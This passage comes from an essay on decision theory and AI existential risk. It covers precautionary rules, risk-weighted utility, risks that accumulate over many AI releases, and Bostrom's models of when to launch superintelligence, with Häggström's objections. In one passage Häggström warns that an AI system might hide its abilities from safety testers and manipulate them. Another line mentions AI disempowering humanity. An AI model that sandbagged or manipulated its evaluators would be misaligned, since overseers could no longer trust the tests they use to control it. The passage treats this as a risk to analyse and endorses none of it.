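This rule avoids Peterson's first conflict. Both AI policies in the table have an EU₁ of −0.1, so the rule compares them by *u*₂, which favors the policy more likely to bring the great benefit. The rule avoids the second conflict by rejecting the trade-offs. It satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity implies that a good enough gamble can justify some chance of any outcome, however bad.

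The drawback of this rule is that it gives reducing extinction risk absolute priority. Suppose that one AI policy carries a 5.0 percent risk of extinction and would also cure most cancers, while another carries a 4.9 percent risk and has no benefits. EU₁ is −0.050 for the first and −0.049 for the second, so the rule requires the second. The cures don't affect the result, and wouldn't even if they were a thousand times more valuable.

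Maxipok also favors the 4.9 percent policy, and Stefánsson notes that the lexical rule implies maxipok when the catastrophe is extinction. But Bostrom defends maxipok because the stakes are so large. On his estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 10¹³ lives in expectation, far more than any cure for cancer could. If surviving this century were worth only five billion lives, as in the earlier example of constant risk, the same reduction would save five million, and the cures might well be worth more. A follower of Bostrom could then set aside maxipok, which is a rule of thumb, but the lexical rule would still require the 4.9 percent policy because it does not depend on how much the catastrophe would destroy.

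Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule on practical grounds. They argue that in some high-stakes decisions the probabilities and utilities are too uncertain for standard decision theory, and that the need to act can justify a simpler model. Stefánsson accepts that the rule may often work better in practice than trying to maximize expected utility. This defense is most convincing when one option is clearly safer. When the risks are close, the rule needs very precise probabilities because the smallest difference determines the choice, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI precisely enough to distinguish 5.0 percent from 4.9 percent.

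### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson's main objection is that the rule depends on thresholds. In his example, a government early in the Covid-19 pandemic has decided that *x* patients needing intensive care would be a catastrophe. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most *x* − 1, and its economists expect a lockdown to cost billions. Then its least trustworthy expert predicts *x*. He might be right, so under the lexical rule no economic gain, however large, can justify avoiding a lockdown. But even if the hospitals have exactly *x* − 1 beds, the worse outcome means only that one patient goes without a bed.

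Either tiny differences have extreme effects under the precautionary rule, or the rule permits cyclic preferences, or it leads to paralysis. If the threshold for catastrophe is sharp, one more patient can turn an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. It seems natural to treat the threshold as vague instead, so that one more patient never has this effect. But officials could then face a series of policies, each leading to one more patient than the one before and enough additional income to compensate. Each policy is better than the one before it, yet the last leads to a definitely catastrophic number of patients, so the first is better than the last and the preferences form a cycle. Officials could avoid the cycle by holding that, in unclear cases, neither of two neighboring policies is permissible, but they would be paralyzed if those were the only two available.

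Extinction may be an exception. Stefánsson grants for the sake of argument that going extinct differs in kind from almost going extinct, but he notes that someone could dispute this, since the difference may be one of how many people ever live. The exception doesn't cover everything that Bostrom and Ord call an existential catastrophe, because a "drastic" loss of humanity's potential is a matter of degree, like the number of patients.

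The probability of a harm can vary by degrees even if the harm itself is binary. Before the physics laboratory CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, feared that it would create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed the lawsuits. Stefánsson thinks the review and the courts were right but could not be absolutely certain. If the critics' arguments raised the probability of disaster at all, the lexical rule required CERN to abandon the experiment, whatever physicists might learn from it. This holds even though every option carries some risk of extinction, because the rule requires choosing the least risky one.

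CERN might have ignored all probabilities below some fixed minimum, but then one more professor's dissent could have raised the estimate just above it. If the minimum is vague, the preferences become circular again. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a series of bargains, each with a little more national income and a little more risk of extinction. Each looks better than the last, until the government has accepted one that is definitely too dangerous.

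So if extinction is binary, the rule's supporters no longer have to say where catastrophe begins, but they still have to say how small a difference in probability can matter. Stefánsson finds this version of the trilemma less troubling because it follows directly from absolute priority and should not surprise anyone drawn to that idea. Supporters can consistently accept that tiny differences in probability have extreme effects, but they must then choose the 4.9 percent policy over the cures and say that CERN should have kept the collider switched off.

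### Risk aversion and Pettigrew's argument

A decision theory can be cautious without giving catastrophe absolute priority. *Risk-weighted expected utility*, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, lets a decision maker give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. If an option has two possible outcomes, its risk-weighted value is

worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

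where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the chance of doing better counts for less. With more than two outcomes, the same adjustment applies to each step up from the worst.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher who can either see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50, but squaring the probability of seeing 100 reduces its value to 25. It seems reasonable for her to prefer the 49, even if every new species gives her the same pleasure.

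Pettigrew argues that this kind of caution can count against preventing extinction, because extinction is not the worst thing that could happen. Suppose that survival has a 70 percent chance of leading to a good future worth +1 and a 30 percent chance of leading to a miserable one worth −1, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected utility of survival is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so survival is better. If the probability of the good future is squared to reflect this caution, the value of survival falls to −1 + 0.49 × 2 = −0.02, and extinction is slightly better. A 71 percent chance of the good future would be enough to make the value positive again.

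Pettigrew's own model is far more optimistic about a long future. He gives a long happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a long miserable one 1 in 10 million, with a mediocre future much likelier than either. The happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad. For a moderately risk-averse person, with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million, although the miserable one is a hundred times less likely. Money spent on preventing extinction makes both futures more probable, so by this person's standards it does harm on balance, and a charity that worked for a peaceful end to humanity would do good.

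This result does not depend on the initial risk of extinction, but it can change with the values assigned to the outcomes. At this level of risk aversion, the conclusion reverses if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as Pettigrew assumes, as it might be if great art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give. The lexical rule would also support the opposite choice if both extinction and the miserable future counted as catastrophes, because preventing extinction lowers the total chance of catastrophe in the model. Cautious decision theories therefore do not all recommend the same precautions.

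Pettigrew extends the argument to people who do not mind risk. In his example, eight hikers are roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain, and the leader has no time to consult the others. They all value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three would rather turn back and five would rather go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious attitudes. Since many people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, everyone might then have reason to favor extinction. Pettigrew does not want anyone to act on this. Many readers will conclude that one of the premises is false, but he is undecided.

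Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that people should adopt the risk attitudes of others, except when acting as their representatives. They suggest that the leader should turn back because it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why it is fine to give someone who may dislike risk a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew has to restrict his principle to harmful risks to get the same answer.

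Deferring to future people is harder still, because present choices affect who will exist and what attitudes they will have. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a person can have a child in her turbulent twenties or wait and have a different child in her stable thirties. The first child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfied life and would grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude favors waiting and the bold child's favors the earlier gamble, so deferring to whichever child she has implies that she should have had the other.

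These replies do not refute the argument for someone who is personally very averse to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even for that person, hastening extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. Working directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming would be better, since replacing a miserable future with a good one is better than replacing it with extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. A peaceful end to humanity is also unrealistic. The likely means of extinction, such as biological weapons or a rush to advanced AI, could make survivors' lives worse, and an AI might disempower humanity without killing everyone.

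This is their most persuasive reply because it does not require rejecting Buchak's theory. But it does not restore a simple case for preventing extinction. A risk-averse person would still consider how a precaution affects the chance of a terrible future, and might reject a ban on AI that made extinction slightly less likely but permanent tyranny slightly more likely.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

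Bostrom's argument multiplies very small reductions in risk by a very large number of lives. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that every theory has implausible implications in such cases. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 0.999 probability of ten years, then a 0.999² probability of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any more life is below 1 in 10²¹. Any theory must imply that such long odds are worth accepting, that the person should at some point refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny added risk, or that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. The paradox matters less to someone who, like Ord, puts the risk from AI at about 1 in 10 and thinks that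 people can substantially reduce it.

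## Does precaution require delaying advanced AI?

Companies release AI systems one at a time, and a single release may add very little to the risk of catastrophe. Anyone who accepts a precautionary principle therefore has to decide whether to apply it to each release or to the whole series. Delay also has a downside, because people go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure.

### Risks that accumulate

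Many versions of the precautionary principle apply only when a possible harm is both severe enough and likely enough. In *Time for caution*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) argues that risks this large typically build up over time, so anyone who applies the principle to one decision at a time will miss them.

Suppose a regulator must block any AI release with at least a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and companies plan 100 releases, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing one. The rule would block none of them, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

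Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle has to govern a series of choices over time. In the example, the regulator could keep a running total of the risk and block the eleventh release, which would take the total above 1 percent. Thoma thinks that people applying even this version would be tempted to procrastinate. Real thresholds are vague, so no single release ever seems to exceed them. People also tend to ignore risks they have already taken. After ten releases without a catastrophe, the regulator may be tempted to restart the count at zero.

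Ignoring past risks may be reasonable, since nobody can now do anything about them. But a regulator who ignores them can still consider future risks. The combined risk from the 90 releases still to come is about 8.6 percent, so a decision about all of them together would still call for precaution.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applied the problem to AI in 2025. She argues that the principle will probably support going ahead if officials consider a single release, because the risk is tiny and the benefits are significant, but will probably support caution if they consider all the releases together. The principle doesn't determine which scope is correct. She doubts that politicians will choose the wider one, given their short-term thinking about climate change.

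Some dangers may also build up without any single system causing a disaster. AI could spread through connected political, economic and military institutions and weaken them until a shock brings them down. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. Banks reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation, but as long as they could borrow from one another, they avoided the failures that would have led to stricter rules. She suggests that governments develop something like the stress tests central banks now use.

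Her paper responds to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think a serious AI accident is more likely to lead to a ban than careful reflection is. If institutions seem sturdy until they collapse, that accident may not come in time. In their reply, they agree with her about the politics and add that a European ban would achieve little if the United States and China carried on. But they argue that an ideal application of the principle would require a ban at some point.

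One of their reasons is that developing AI now makes further development more likely, as society comes to depend on it. If the first release in the example raises the chance that the other 99 will follow by 10 percentage points, it adds its own 0.1 percent risk and about 0.94 percent from the later releases, which together exceed the trigger. They also argue that the risk rises every year and must eventually exceed whatever level the principle allows. This works if each release is riskier than the last, or if the regulator adds the risks together. If each release adds only 0.1 percent and the regulator considers them separately, none ever reaches the trigger, and Vredenburgh's problem remains.

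Adding the risks together is difficult in general. Stefánsson points out that a planner might have to evaluate together all the policies and products they will ever consider, which is not feasible. Adding the risks might be more manageable for AI, because only a few companies build the most capable systems. A regulator could set a total risk allowance of 1 percent and divide it among 100 releases. But each release could then add only about 0.01 percent, and nobody can measure the risk from AI that precisely.

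In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives a similar warning about the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2 percent. If companies released each new model at a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

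The scope of a precautionary principle matters less to someone who maximizes expected utility. A 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, whether or not the risk meets the principle's threshold for action. That person still needs to weigh those deaths against the expected benefits of releasing the system.

### What waiting costs

Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay, depending on whose interests he counts. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took an impersonal view. Even very long delays can be worthwhile on that view if they reduce existential risk, as he notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). For example, if civilization could flourish for a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would use up 1 percent of that time, and lowering extinction risk by about one percentage point would make up for it.

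The 2026 paper takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. These people cannot wait ten million years, and about 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

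(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97 percent.

Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be about 67 percent. Even 33 percent is more than three times Ord's estimate of the risk from unaligned AI, so on this view a person who accepts his estimate could still favor launching if these were the only two options.

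### When safety improves over time

A patient might also postpone an operation until surgeons become more skilled. In Bostrom's next model, 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching now, and let *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, let *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The delay that maximizes life expectancy is

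(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk of launching now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

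Both very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk favor an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, waiting a year removes only half a percentage point of risk. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting loses more lives in expectation than it saves. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, most of it is gone within two years, and there is little reason to wait longer.

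If progress cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, a longer wait is worthwhile. The first year removes five percentage points of risk. After about nine years the risk is down to 19 percent, and another year would remove only about two more points, which roughly equals the loss from people dying during that year.

The best delay is longest when the initial risk is very high and falls slowly. With a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay is 31 years, even though more than half of the people alive today would die before the launch. If the risk were 99 percent and never fell, the best choice would be never to launch, because launching would give people an expected 14 more years of life instead of 40.

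These results assume that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future, meaning they value benefits less the later they come. Discounting usually favors waiting, because it reduces the value of living for centuries much more than the value of surviving the next few decades. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 97 percent limit in the simple model falls to about 44 percent. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would be about 72 percent. When the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting favors an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

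People may also value their next ten years more than ten extra years a thousand years from now. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death. Bostrom finds that a moderate preference of this kind makes the best delays somewhat longer.

Treatments for aging could also change the results. If they arrived without superintelligence, most people could wait much longer for it to become safe. Bostrom gives an example in which age-related decline will soon drop by 90 percent. Waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. But waiting would become more dangerous if AI systems short of superintelligence made wars or engineered pandemics more likely.

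### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. In his model, progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, stays fast for about another year, and then slows. The best pause at that stage is often between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios, people do better by speeding up development before that point, so that they reach this productive period sooner.

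He summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly toward the capability and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. This is an argument for a delay, but for one much shorter and later than the indefinite bans some critics of AI propose.

The advice depends on researchers learning a lot from the finished system. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80 percent of the time. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. He also stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

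Häggström is more pessimistic about testing. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet, and a clever system might hide its abilities from the testers. A system dangerously good at manipulating people could also manipulate the testers. If he is right, the period just before launch would improve safety less than Bostrom's model assumes, which would weaken the case for hurrying to reach it.

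Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. It also treats the launch date as something one person could set, but many actors influence it and attempts to change it have side effects. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or drive research into secret or military programs. It might also let computing power accumulate, making progress more sudden when the pause ends.

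These dangers vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also continue after it had served its purpose. An international ban could stop research from moving elsewhere, but with strict enforcement it might become permanent. Bostrom has long counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He suggests the United States and China could instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle.

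### Who bears the risk, and who decides?

An average can hide that a launch helps some people at the expense of others. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life and the risk of extinction is 30 percent. Someone with 10 years left would gain, because their expected remaining life would rise to 21 years (0.7 × 30). Someone with 60 years left would lose, because theirs would fall to 56 years (0.7 × 80). For the average person, with 40 years left, it would rise to 42 years (0.7 × 60), so under the model, launching is better even though it is bad for the young.

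Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor launching superintelligence even earlier, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A later launch would be favored if life beyond about 70 added little value, because the old would have less to gain and the young would still have decades to lose. Bostrom rejects that idea, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

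Häggström objects to AI companies making the decision for everyone else. In his 2025 paper, a taxi driver asks a family whether he should try to jump the gap in a drawbridge that has begun to open. This would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse, and points out that the driver at least asks. AI companies expose eight billion people to a risk he puts well above 10 percent, and have asked almost none of them. He thinks the companies should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

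The taxi example doesn't answer Bostrom's argument about benefits, since curing most diseases is worth far more than saving five minutes. The point about consent is harder to dismiss. A heart patient may reasonably choose a dangerous operation, but a surgeon may not perform it on someone who has declined.

Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, because any one person could veto the launch. In the 2025 paper he asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, he calls for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Majority support would still expose a minority to a risk they had rejected, so it is a weaker protection than patients have.

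The reply also criticizes Bostrom for considering only people alive today and mostly ignoring what they want apart from their own well-being. Häggström cares about future generations and thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life that carried a substantial risk of killing everyone. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives but expects it to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents. Concern for people not yet born would not cancel out in this way.

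In replies to commenters, Bostrom said he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth examining separately. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future, so the impersonal view is even further from how they make decisions.

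This is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but even modest concern for future generations changes the result. One commenter modified the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the acceptable delay grows from about 9 years to almost 20, and the risk at launch drops from 19 percent to about 6 percent.
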